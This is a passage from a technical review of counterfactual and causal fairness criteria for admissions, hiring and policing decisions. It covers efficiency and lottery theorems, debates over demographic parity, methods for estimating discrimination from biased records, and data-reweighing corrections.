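To meet the criterion, the college rejects 25 applicants with a 90 per cent chance of graduating and admits 25 with a 10 per cent chance. Diversity stays the same and nobody in group 1 benefits. Anyone who cares about graduation would prefer the first policy, however much they care about diversity.

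All these decision-makers rank applicants within a group the same way, by their chance of graduating. If a college admits a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one from the same group, swapping them produces more graduates without affecting diversity. An efficient policy must therefore have a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it.

With two groups, the college has only two cut-offs to choose. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two equations on them, and filling the available places adds a third. The cut-offs can satisfy all three only by coincidence, and after a slight change in the applicants they no longer would. So a policy that meets the criterion almost always departs from the cut-offs, which makes possible a swap that everyone prefers.

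Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on the ranking within each group. They may differ in how much they value diversity.
- No large block of applicants has exactly the same value. (The invented college breaks this condition, but an improving swap exists there anyway.)
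- Each group can include applicants worth admitting.
- For path-specific fairness, W sorts applicants into a finite number of categories, and at least two of these can contain members of every group. Conditional principal fairness needs every category to be able to contain members of every group.

The theorem covers counterfactual fairness because a rule that is fair at every test score is also fair on average within any category of scores. It holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants, a precise mathematical term that allows for rare exceptions.

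Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that no efficient policy can satisfy it in one common case, where the under-represented group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups follow beta distributions with the same spread parameter.

They also simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with places for half of them. A third of the applicants belonged to group 1, which had fewer educational opportunities. Their equations give average test scores of 51 in group 1 and 60 in group 0. They set λ to 0.25 and calculated the best policy under each causal criterion. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more people from group 1.

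### When the only fair policy is a lottery

In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with a probability of one half, whatever their score. Path-specific fairness applied to the path G → E → T → D required the same.

This happens because the effect of group membership varies from person to person. With the cut-offs of 50 and 60, for example, applicants from group 1 who scored 55 might differ in how many points they lost because of their group. Half would have scored 65 in group 0, and the other half would have scored 58. The committee sees the same score for all of them and admits them all, but if they had been in group 0, it would have admitted only the half who scored 65.

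The committee could fix this by also admitting applicants from group 0 who score 58. But some of those applicants would have scored 45 in group 1, so the committee must now also admit people from group 1 who score 45. It must keep making corrections like this until everyone has the same chance of admission.

The proof is short when any score is possible in the other group. Let d(x) be the probability of admission for someone with covariates x, and let x* be the covariates with the highest probability. Counterfactual fairness requires

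d(x*) = Σₓ d(x) × Pr(X(g′) = x | X = x*),

where X(g′) is what the applicant's covariates would have been in group g′. The right-hand side is a weighted average of admission probabilities in that group. An average can equal the highest probability only if everyone in it has that probability, so everyone in group g′ does. Applying the same equation to the remaining applicants in the first group gives them that probability too.

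The theorem has these conditions:

- There are finitely many combinations of covariates, and each occurs in the population.
- The criterion must hold for every combination of recorded covariates, so W is all of X.
- Some applicants with any given covariates would have had each of the other possible combinations if they had belonged to another group. Traits that group membership does not affect stay fixed.

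The decision can then depend only on traits that group membership does not affect. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but not by test score.

The theorem does not cover the exact 10-point penalty, because each score in group 1 corresponds to a single score in group 0. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways. This seems right for test scores, so the simplest illustration of counterfactual fairness is also an unusually favourable one.

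### Averages, luck and the purpose of a constraint

**Constraining only average effects.** The lottery result does not apply to Nabi and Shpitser's criterion, because that criterion does not have to hold for every combination of covariates. If the effect of group membership varies from person to person, a college might admit 40 per cent of group 1 and would also have admitted 40 per cent of them had they belonged to group 0, though not the same individuals. That satisfies a criterion about the average. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept this point but say that such policies are typically still Pareto dominated. Their theorem supports this if the criterion must hold within two or more categories of applicants, but it does not cover a single average over everyone.

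Fairness criteria that compare averages across whole groups also protect individuals less, as *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues. For example, a university can admit women and men at equal rates by choosing the women who faced the fewest barriers and rejecting the rest.

A limit on the gap between groups' average scores may not hold for the decisions based on those scores. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a company that has hired 49 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men. A model that knows only the applicant's gender gives women a score of 0.49 and men a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. A developer who constrains an average effect should therefore apply the constraint to the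 final decision.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) assume that a student's underlying ability V can be recovered from the records and is independent of the student's group. They treat everything else that affects the records, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, as luck, and draw that luck afresh in both the real and the imagined world. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness requires only that predictions for equally able students have the same distribution in every group.

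This version permits more than a lottery, because it no longer asks what one student's own score would have been. Generali Lince and colleagues also derive the most accurate predictor that satisfies it:

1. Rank the student's original prediction among those for equally able students in the same group.
2. Find the prediction at that rank in each group.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

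Suppose the groups are the same size, and a student from group 1 has a predicted grade of 58, at the 70th percentile for her ability and group. A student from group 0 with the same ability and percentile has a predicted grade of 66. Both then get the average, 62. The method's weak point is its measure of ability, which Generali Lince and colleagues take as known.

**Fairness as a constraint.** Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, gives a broader reply in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). He describes the criterion as a filter on the information a predictor may use. Within that limit, a developer can build the most accurate predictor possible. In Silva's view, anyone who expects the criterion to produce Pareto-efficient decisions has "seriously misunderstood it", because it was never meant to do so.

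Silva also separates predictions from decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of first-year grades, then use them in an admissions rule that also sets a minimum intake of students from poorer backgrounds. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply counterfactual fairness directly to decisions, as earlier papers did. Silva admits that the abstract of the 2017 paper blurred the distinction.

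This is a good answer to the dominance result. The theorem applies only to decision-makers who place no value on the constraint itself, and someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect a person's prospects may tolerate fewer graduates in order to satisfy it. It is a weaker answer to the lottery result, because there the filter removes everything the college knows about its applicants' preparation. A developer could avoid that outcome by assuming more about how scores in the two groups correspond, but would have to defend the assumption.

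Silva takes more seriously the criticism that a counterfactually fair prediction can lead a college to admit someone who is likely to fail, since an applicant who faced barriers before college may face them afterwards too. He replies that institutions could share the burden of failure, for example by helping struggling students to transfer or by using public funds to reduce the risk to disadvantaged borrowers.

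### Does counterfactual fairness amount to equal selection rates?

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, are much simpler to check than a counterfactual. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are practically the same. They make two claims:

- Any counterfactually fair predictor gives every group the same distribution of predictions.
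- Any predictor with equal distributions can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial change.

The first claim is correct if background factors are independent of group and the criterion covers every causal path from group to decision. A counterfactually fair rule then treats the same background factors in the same way whatever a person's group. Because these factors have the same distribution in every group, the decisions do too.

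Without that independence, selection rates can differ. Suppose the 10-point penalty applies to everyone in group 1, but people from that group tend to apply only if they are unusually strong. Of 100 applicants from each group, 40 in group 0 and 55 in group 1 have a background of at least 60. The cut-offs of 60 and 50 are still counterfactually fair, but they admit 40 per cent of group 0 and 55 per cent of group 1. Path-specific fairness does not generally imply equal rates either, because it allows some differences between groups.

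For the second claim, Rosenblatt and Witter take a predictor with equal distributions and declare its output the estimate of the person's background. The prediction then depends only on "background", so it is counterfactually fair by construction. Silva objects that calling a number "background" does not make it a cause. The true counterfactual depends on how each person's score would have changed, which this procedure does not test.

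In his counterexample, each group's scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose the average is 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A college admits everyone at least one standard deviation above their own group's average, so the cut-offs are 70 and 60. It admits the same share of each group, about 16 per cent.

Suppose an applicant from group 1 scored 65 and was admitted. Let ρ be the correlation between the score a person would get in one group and the score the same person would get in the other.

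| Correlation (ρ) | Her expected score in group 0 | Her chance of admission in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 39% |

The college treats her fairly if ρ is 1 but not if it is 0.5. Both values fit the same records, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Equal selection rates therefore do not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that Nilforoshan and colleagues start with a fixed causal model, whereas their own approach lets them build one to suit the predictor. But a causal model chosen to make a predictor look fair provides no information about the people being judged, so Silva's argument is stronger on the second claim.

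*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having established the equivalence. Generali Lince and colleagues agree with Silva. They show that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness means equal distributions of predictions among equally able people, which is stricter than equal distributions overall.

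*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for women and men at Berkeley, provided that no hidden factor confounds the relationships between gender, department and admission. The 14-point gap in admission rates would then violate counterfactual fairness even if every department treated women and men alike. Someone who considers the choice of department a legitimate influence on admission needs a path-specific criterion instead.

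Equal rates can also harm people in every group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* with diabetes screening, which generally benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. They estimate that 76 per cent of white patients and 93 per cent of Asian patients are above that level. A health system could equalise screening rates by screening the riskiest 85 per cent of each group. It would then screen white patients with a risk of only about 1 per cent, for whom the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2 per cent, who would have benefited.

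## Estimating causal criteria from records of biased decisions

Nilforoshan and colleagues assumed that their hypothetical college had complete causal knowledge. In practice, an analyst has to estimate how a person's group affected a decision, using records that biased decision-makers helped create. The estimate depends on what it means to change someone's group, who appears in the records, what the recorded outcome measures, and which causes went unrecorded.

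### What it means to change someone's race

A causal effect is the difference between what happens to a person who receives a treatment and what would have happened to the same person without it. American courts apply similar reasoning to discrimination. In a 2020 decision on Title VII, the Supreme Court described a test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

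Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong because race is a social category that consists partly of things a causal graph treats as its effects, such as where people live, which schools they attend and how others respond to them. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the problem with a job applicant called Jamal who went to Howard University, a historically Black university. If we imagine him as white but keep his name and his degree, we change more than one thing, because both now mean something different to an employer.

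The objection also applies to the college admissions graph, which has an arrow from group to educational opportunities and so assumes that the two are separate. If poor access to good schools is part of what it means to belong to the group, group membership is not a separate cause that can be changed. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that path-specific fairness has the same problem, because it still switches race from one value to another at the top of a causal diagram.

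Kohler-Hausmann also regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, which both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. On this view, an investigator needs an account of the social practices that make up the category and a moral theory of fair treatment given those practices, and a measured effect can't replace either.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed avoiding the first part of this objection by studying the effect of perceived race. The treatment is then something that happens to the decision-maker, such as reading a name, and an experimenter can change it.

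In the résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago, researchers randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés. Qualifications therefore could not differ systematically between the groups, and the researchers did not need to adjust for anything. Employers called applicants with white-sounding names more often, and they also responded more to the quality of the résumé when the name sounded white.

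Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that varying the names on résumés isolates race. Other experiments have shown that Black-sounding names also lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record. Suppose employers call 9 per cent of white-sounding applicants and 6 per cent of Black-sounding ones. The researchers then add details to every résumé that make a middle-class background and a clean record obvious, and the gap falls from 3 points to 2. The effect of perceived race is 3 points if assumptions about class and crime are part of perceiving someone as Black, but 2 points if they are separate beliefs that the name triggers, and sending more résumés won't settle which figure is right.

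The larger figure is often the relevant one for a claim of disparate treatment, because an employer who infers a criminal record from an applicant's race is practising statistical discrimination. The case is harder if the applicant's name suggests poverty and the employer would also reject a white applicant whose name suggested poverty.

An experimenter can test for this by using many names. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a summary of more specific features, as red is a summary of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at every shade of red, we can accurately say that redness causes the pecking. The summary works if nearly all the specific features have effects close to their average. So we can reasonably attribute a reduction in calls to race if almost every Black-sounding name reduces them by a similar amount, but not if only the names associated with poverty do. Mossé and colleagues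 accept that someone still has to decide which features belong in the summary, but their method makes that choice explicit, so others can challenge it.

Other philosophers defend a counterfactual test as one part of a definition. Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, argue that a process discriminates against someone only if it would probably have treated them differently as a member of another group. They give two hypothetical cases:

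- A company buys machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. A woman who lost hers would have been likelier to keep it as a man, so the case meets the condition.
- In an imaginary country, only age affects whether prisoners reoffend, and male and female prisoners happen to differ in age. A parole rule that uses age favours one sex, but a woman's age would be the same if she were a man, so the case does not meet it.

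Loi and colleagues don't claim that the condition is sufficient. A firm that needs a Spanish speaker may reject a man who would have spoken Spanish if he had been Hispanic, and few people would call its language test unfair. This concedes part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument, because a moral judgement is still needed to decide which cases are unfair. Their first example is also easier than most cases involving race, since nobody disputes that sex affects height.

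Changing perceptions therefore gives the causal question a clear meaning for one decision at one moment. It helps much less with counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because that requires knowing what a person's schooling and test scores would have been in another group, and an experimenter cannot assign those by changing a name.

### Who gets into the records

Most investigators can't run an experiment, so they have to use existing records. Police files list the people officers stopped but omit those they saw and left alone, and a biased decision may be the reason for the omission. With selective labels, by contrast, an analyst at least knows who faced the decision.

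*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how bias in whom officers stop can hide discrimination in what they do next. Suppose officers encounter 100 white and 100 minority civilians committing assault, and the same numbers jaywalking. They stop everyone for assault, but only minority civilians for jaywalking.

| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
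| Stopped for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 50 | 60 |
| Stopped for jaywalking | 0 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 0 | 20 |
| All recorded stops | 100 | 200 |
| Share of recorded stops with force | 50% | 40% |

Officers used force against 80 minority civilians and 50 white civilians in identical situations. But if the files don't give the reason for the stop, officers appear to treat minority civilians more gently, because the jaywalkers, against whom officers seldom use force, lower the minority average.

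Knox and colleagues avoid the question of what race is by imagining a different person in the same encounter, with the same place, time and behaviour. They then correct the comparison using ρ, the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Let F₁ be the rate of force in recorded stops of minority civilians and F₀ the rate for white civilians. The extra force due to race, per recorded minority stop, is

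F₁ − (1 − ρ)F₀.

In the example, half the minority stops were for jaywalking, so the answer is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.15. Over 200 stops, that is 30 extra uses of force (80 instead of 50). The formula assumes that officers record every use of force, that they never stop anyone only for being white, and that the two groups' encounters were comparable to begin with, given the covariates.

Knox and colleagues reanalysed a study of police force in New York from 2003 to 2013. An analyst who ignored bias in stops would conclude that 10 per cent of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Correcting for that bias raises the figure to 39 per cent. For handcuffing, the estimated number of people affected by racial bias rises from 10,000 to about 56,000.

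The correction depends heavily on ρ, which the police files don't show. Knox and colleagues put it at 0.32 for Black civilians, based on earlier research on stops. (A later *Corrigendum* concerns the ρ values behind one table of their estimates.) As a share of all force against minority civilians, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − ρ)F₀/F₁. The uncorrected 10 per cent implies that F₀/F₁ is 0.9. A ρ of 0.32 then gives 39 per cent, as published, while 0.1 would give 19 per cent and 0.5 would give 55 per cent. All three are well above 10 per cent, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

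### Measuring bias at a later stage

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) replies that biased selection need not prevent a study of later decisions. In its example, a police officer makes an arrest, then a prosecutor reads the file and decides whether to press charges. The officer's perception of the person's race may have influenced the arrest, but the arrest happened before the prosecutor formed any perception of the person's race. An analyst can therefore ask what the prosecutor would have done if the same file had described a person of a different race.

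Let M be 1 for people who were arrested, Y(b) the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black, and Y(w) the decision if the prosecutor perceives the person as white. The quantity to estimate is

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1].

With Z for the race the prosecutor perceived and X for the recorded covariates, the records reveal this quantity under two conditions:

- **Subset ignorability.** Y(b) and Y(w) are independent of Z among arrested people with the same X. This holds if X contains everything in the file that affects the decision.
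- **Overlap.** Arrested people of both races exist at every value of X.

The analyst divides the cases into sets whose members have the same covariates, finds the gap in charging rates within each set, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the set's share of arrests. This is a benchmark test with its causal assumptions stated explicitly.

The same conditions would help in analysing the assault and jaywalking stops if the files gave the reason for each stop. Among assault stops, officers used force against 60 per cent of minority civilians and 50 per cent of white civilians, so the effect of race is 10 percentage points. Among jaywalking stops there are no white civilians, so overlap fails and the analyst cannot estimate the effect of race.

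Gaebler and colleagues simulated officers who discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports, and prosecutors who then discriminated in charging. When the analyst had each person's race, criminal history and report, the estimates centred on the true bias in charging, no matter how biased the arrests were. When the report was missing, the estimates were too low. Based on the middle of the range of published settings, a true gap of 30 points would be estimated at about 28. That error is small, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 30 per cent of runs, because they don't account for a missing variable.

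The method was then applied to felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. After adjustment, prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 3.7). They charged Black people 0.8 points less often than similar white people, but the interval includes zero (−1.8 to 0.2).

### Where the two sides disagree

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) respond in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* by examining when subset ignorability would hold for police use of force. If the analysis doesn't account for the reason for the stop, the condition would hold in the jaywalking example only if officers were as ready to use force against jaywalkers as against people committing assault. More generally, they prove that the condition fails unless selection bias and omitted-variable bias cancel exactly. They call this cancellation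 "knife-edge" and see no reason to expect it in practice.

The proof is compatible with Gaebler and colleagues' argument, because if the analyst has recorded everything that affects the second decision, both biases are zero and don't need to cancel. Knox and colleagues themselves show that subset ignorability holds if no unrecorded factor affects both the stop and what follows. The dispute is therefore about how complete the records are.

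A prosecutor who works from a written file may come close to meeting the condition. An officer who stops someone and then uses force does not, because the same suspicion or bad mood can influence both decisions without being recorded. Gaebler and colleagues accept that it is hard to isolate later discrimination when one person makes both decisions, and they mention police use of force as an example. Their reply is convincing for charging decisions but not for most studies of force.

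It also measures only discrimination by the prosecutor. If an officer writes a harsher report about a Black suspect and the prosecutor takes it at face value, the prosecutor has not discriminated by this measure. In the county's drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates, but 62 per cent of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of residents. To estimate the combined effect of arrests and charging, an analyst has to start with everyone the police stopped, and the estimate still leaves out bias in the stops.

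Selection can also exaggerate discrimination. A note called *bias both ways* describes a hypothetical police force with two types of officer. Some are diligent and fairly restrained, while others are lazy and violent, especially towards minorities. The violent officers make few stops, but a larger share of their stops are of minorities. Officers use force in 300 of 800 minority stops and 60 of 600 white stops, a gap of 28 points, but the true effect of race on force among people already stopped is only 25 points. Knox and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that force is no more likely in stops made because of race than in stops the officer would have made anyway. The 28-point gap still understates the total harm to the minority civilians in the records. A quarter of their stops would not have happened had they been white, so the formula with ρ gives 30 points.

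Better data can avoid much of this argument. Knox and colleagues note that counts of everyone the police encountered, stopped or not, would make the overall effect of race on police use of force much easier to estimate. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used equivalent data for speeding, the phone locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, which show how fast people drove whether or not an officer stopped them. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Because speed came from the phones rather than police records, biased stops could not affect which drivers were in the data. The study covers only one company's drivers and one offence.

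### One gap in ratings, two explanations

Even complete records can mislead if the label is biased. Suppose an employer's performance ratings average 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1. Two explanations fit:

- **Docked ratings.** Both groups perform equally well, and supervisors take 10 points off everyone in group 1.
- **Worse training.** Supervisors rate everyone accurately, but the company trained group 1 badly, which lowered each person's performance by 10 points.

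Let U be an employee's performance without either disadvantage, with the same distribution in both groups, and let G be 1 for group 1. Under both explanations,

rating = U − 10G.

The two produce identical data but have different implications for a group 1 employee rated 55 at a company that wants to promote people whose performance is at least 60.

| | Docked ratings | Worse training |
|---|---|---|
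| Her actual performance | 65 | 55 |
| Her rating if she had been in group 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Best estimate of performance | Rating + 10 | Rating |
| Most direct remedy | Correct the ratings | Train her |

Either choice does harm if it rests on the wrong explanation. Suppose ratings in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If supervisors docked points from group 1 and the employer does nothing, it promotes 50 per cent of group 0 and 16 per cent of group 1, and members of group 1 need a true performance of 70. If a lack of training was the cause and the employer adds 10 points to group 1's ratings, it promotes half of each group. But the people promoted from group 1 have an average performance of 58, compared with 68 for group 0, and they move into harder jobs still without the training.

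Counterfactual fairness treats this employee as a 65 in both cases, because it removes the whole effect of group membership. Path-specific fairness can treat the cases differently, because an employer could reject the path through supervisors' ratings and accept the path through training. An employer that provided the bad training would have trouble defending its acceptance of that path. Beigang's criterion lets a characteristic affect a prediction only as much as it affects the true outcome, so it would allow no penalty for group 1 in the first case and up to 10 points in the second. To apply it, though, the employer must already know how group membership affects performance.

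A causal criterion thus determines what to remove once someone has established what caused the gap. The ratings can't establish the cause, and some methods simply assume one. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) proposes predicting both the ratings and the inputs from group membership, subtracting those predictions, and training a model on what is left. In this example, that has the same effect as adding 10 points for group 1. Rehill deliberately treats group differences as errors in measurement or modelling, and considers this the safest assumption given how often researchers have used poor measurements to claim innate differences between groups. That history justifies caution about claims of innate differences. But bad training can lower performance in a group with the same innate ability, so the assumption doesn't establish which correction an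 employer needs.

Outside evidence can help show whether supervisors docked points from group 1 or worse training lowered its performance. The employer could ask people who don't know the employees to rate samples of their work. The gap between the groups should disappear if supervisors docked points and remain if training was the cause. Suppose the blind raters find a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Supervisors then account for the other 4, and the best estimate for the employee rated 55 is 59, just below the standard for promotion. The employer could also give supervisors identical work under different names, or offer better training to a random selection of group 1 and see whether their performance improves. Sales figures would be a weaker check if managers give group 1 the worst territories, because those figures would also be biased.

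### Hidden causes and disputed graphs

The analyst can't check directly for causes that nobody recorded, but can calculate how strong one would have to be to change the result. In the charging study, the main candidates are things like forensic evidence, which prosecutors used and the researchers' data left out. Gaebler and colleagues used a method by Cinelli and Hazlett, which describes a hidden factor with two numbers. One, R²_Z, is the share of the remaining variation in race that the factor would explain after adjusting for the recorded covariates. The other, R²_Y, is the share of the remaining variation in charging decisions that it would explain after adjusting for race as well. The factor could change the estimated gap by at most

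(s_Y / s_Z) × √[R²_Y × R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z)],

where s_Y and s_Z are the standard deviations of that remaining variation. The published confidence interval implies a ratio s_Y / s_Z of about 0.8 for the comparison by race. This gives a rough scale:

| Share of remaining variation explained, in both race and charging | Largest change in the racial gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 4 points |
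| 10% | 9 points |

A very weak hidden factor could therefore erase the 0.8-point estimate, and a moderate one could turn it into a gap most people would consider serious. For the comparison by sex, a hidden factor that explained a little over 2 per cent of both could erase the 2.5-point estimate.

Gaebler and colleagues used recorded factors to judge how strong a hidden one could plausibly be. A hidden factor as strong as criminal history or the use of a weapon would not reverse either result, but one as strong as the alleged offence or the police district could reverse the result for race. In the most extreme comparison, a factor as strong as all the covariates except the alleged offence could produce a racial gap of more than 13 points. They conclude that race and sex have limited effects on charging in this county. That is reasonable if the files contain most of what prosecutors saw,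 and their model did predict charging decisions well. However, the estimates alone are also consistent with a moderate racial bias.

Counterfactual fairness is similarly sensitive. The college in the earlier example uses a cut-off of 60 for group 0 and 50 for group 1, because belonging to group 1 appears to lower test scores by 10 points. If 4 of those points actually come from living in a region with poor schools, where more of group 1 happens to live, then the effect of group membership is only 6 points. In that case, an applicant from group 1 who scored 52 gets in, but would have scored 58 in group 0 and been turned away.

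If scores in group 1 average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, about 16 per cent of its applicants are in this position. If the groups are equal in size, a weak correlation of about 0.2 between group and background is enough for the hidden cause to produce this result. The college's records would look the same as before.

Whether the original cut-offs are fair also depends on how the region enters the causal graph. If families in group 1 live there because landlords elsewhere turned them away, the 4 points are part of the effect of group membership, and the original cut-offs are fair. Two analysts who disagree about this housing history could reach different conclusions about one applicant in six from the same data.

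When the evidence can't settle such a question, the analyst can report a range. Here, the effect of group membership is between 6 and 10 points, so applicants from group 1 who scored 54 or more get the same decision under either graph, and only those between 50 and 54 are in doubt. Liu and colleagues' 2026 bounds for missing outcomes likewise show which conclusions hold whatever the unknown values are. A range is useful only if the analyst can justify its endpoints. If the region could account for anywhere from none to all of the 10 points, the range is too wide to help with applicants who scored between 50 and 60.

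### Evidence for a causal claim

Before claiming that group membership caused a difference in treatment, an analyst needs evidence on each of these points:

- **The change.** State whose perception or which characteristic would be different, at what moment, and what would stay the same. For a changed name, show that several names for each group give similar results.
- **The decision-maker's information.** Obtain the file the decision-maker used, and find out by interview or observation what else they knew. The use of the same file for two decisions by different people is much easier to defend than two decisions by one person on the spot.
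- **Entry into the records.** Find out who could have been in the data and was not, from a source that the decision-maker did not control. Without one, give results for a range of values of ρ.
- **Comparable people.** Show that both groups appear at each level of the covariates, and limit the claim to the levels where they do.
- **The label.** Check it in at least a sample against a second measure, produced by people who did not know the person's group.
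- **The graph.** Ask people who know the institution to defend each important arrow, repeat the analysis under the most credible alternative, and report how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse the result, compared with a recorded factor that readers can judge.

Analysts often can't get some of this evidence. If they can't tell how people entered the records, for example, they can still report that officers used force in 40 per cent of recorded minority stops and 50 per cent of recorded white stops, as long as they also explain why those figures don't show which group the officers treated worse.

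## Correcting the data, the label or the training

A developer who has some idea of how bias entered the records can try to correct for it in the training data, the label, the training procedure or the finished model's output. Every method assumes something about what the records would have looked like without the bias. If the assumption is wrong, the correction can make the model less accurate without making it fairer.

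### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

The obvious correction is to delete the column for race or sex. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) tested this on four datasets with a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of simple questions. The table shows the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions.

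| Dataset | Gap with the column | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| American census income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Communities and crime | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Deleting the protected characteristic halved the gap in the Dutch census data but did almost nothing in the other datasets. The American census data have a column for family relationship with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can infer most people's sex from it. Kamiran and Calders also deleted the columns most closely correlated with the protected characteristic, which reduced the gap further but also reduced accuracy.

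Most of the alternatives need the protected characteristic at least during training, because a developer can't correct a gap between groups without knowing who is in each one.

### Changing the data

Suppose a firm has records on 50 people from each of two groups, and managers marked 30 people in group A and 10 in group B as worth hiring. The rates are 60 and 20 per cent. Kamiran and Calders describe two ways to remove the 40-point gap before training.

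**Relabelling** changes some of the recorded answers:

1. Train a model on the original labels and use it to score everyone.
2. Take the people in group B with unfavourable labels and the highest scores, and make their labels favourable.
3. Take the same number of people in group A with favourable labels and the lowest scores, and make their labels unfavourable.

The number of labels to change in each group is the gap multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total, or 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Both groups then have 20 favourable labels. The method changes the labels of borderline cases because this should reduce the model's accuracy least.

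**Reweighing** leaves the labels alone and makes some people count for more. Each person's weight is

(share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both.

Half the records are from group B and 40 per cent of all records have a favourable label. If group and label were unrelated, 20 per cent of the records would be from group B with a favourable label. The actual figure is 10 per cent, so each of those records gets a weight of 2.

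| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, favourable | 30 | 2/3 | 20 |
| Group A, unfavourable | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, favourable | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Group B, unfavourable | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups end with a favourable rate of 40 per cent. During training, a mistake about a person with a weight of 2 counts twice.

The weights are calculated the same way whether or not bias caused the original gap. If prejudiced managers marked down group B, the weights may correct for that. But if the labels accurately recorded who repaid a loan, a model trained with the weights will overestimate how often group B repays, and some members of the group will get loans they can't afford.

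Kamiran and Calders had both situations in mind. In one of their examples, several researchers survey hospital patients, and the one covering Eindhoven is quicker than the others to record anxiety, though it is reasonable to assume that patients there are no more anxious than those elsewhere. In another, a bank uses ethnicity as a stand-in for whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage. The bank's predictions may be accurate, but the law forbids using ethnicity this way. The correction brings the predictions into line with the law without making the data more accurate.

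On the census income data, a version of reweighing that duplicates some borderline cases and drops others cut the decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. Accuracy here means agreement with the original labels, which Kamiran and Calders accept is a debatable target when those labels are biased. In the hiring example, a model that reproduced the relabelled data perfectly would score 80 per cent against the original labels, even if all 20 label changes were right.

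### Correcting the label

The most direct way to fix a bad label is to replace it with a better one. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic illness instead of medical costs, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled. Rambachan and colleagues point out that health has no single obvious measure, and that cost was just the convenient choice. When there is no obvious measure, a developer can train models on several measures and compare whom each model selects.

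Sometimes no better measure exists. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to infer the unbiased labels from the biased ones. They assume that the unbiased labels satisfy a fairness criterion chosen by the developer, such as equal favourable rates, and that the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as the amount of bias allows. With equal favourable rates as the criterion, this implies that

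true odds of a favourable label = e^λ × recorded odds,

with the same λ for every member of a group. If e^λ is 8/3, someone with a recorded chance of 27 per cent has a true chance of 50 per cent, and someone recorded at 77 per cent has a true chance of 90 per cent.

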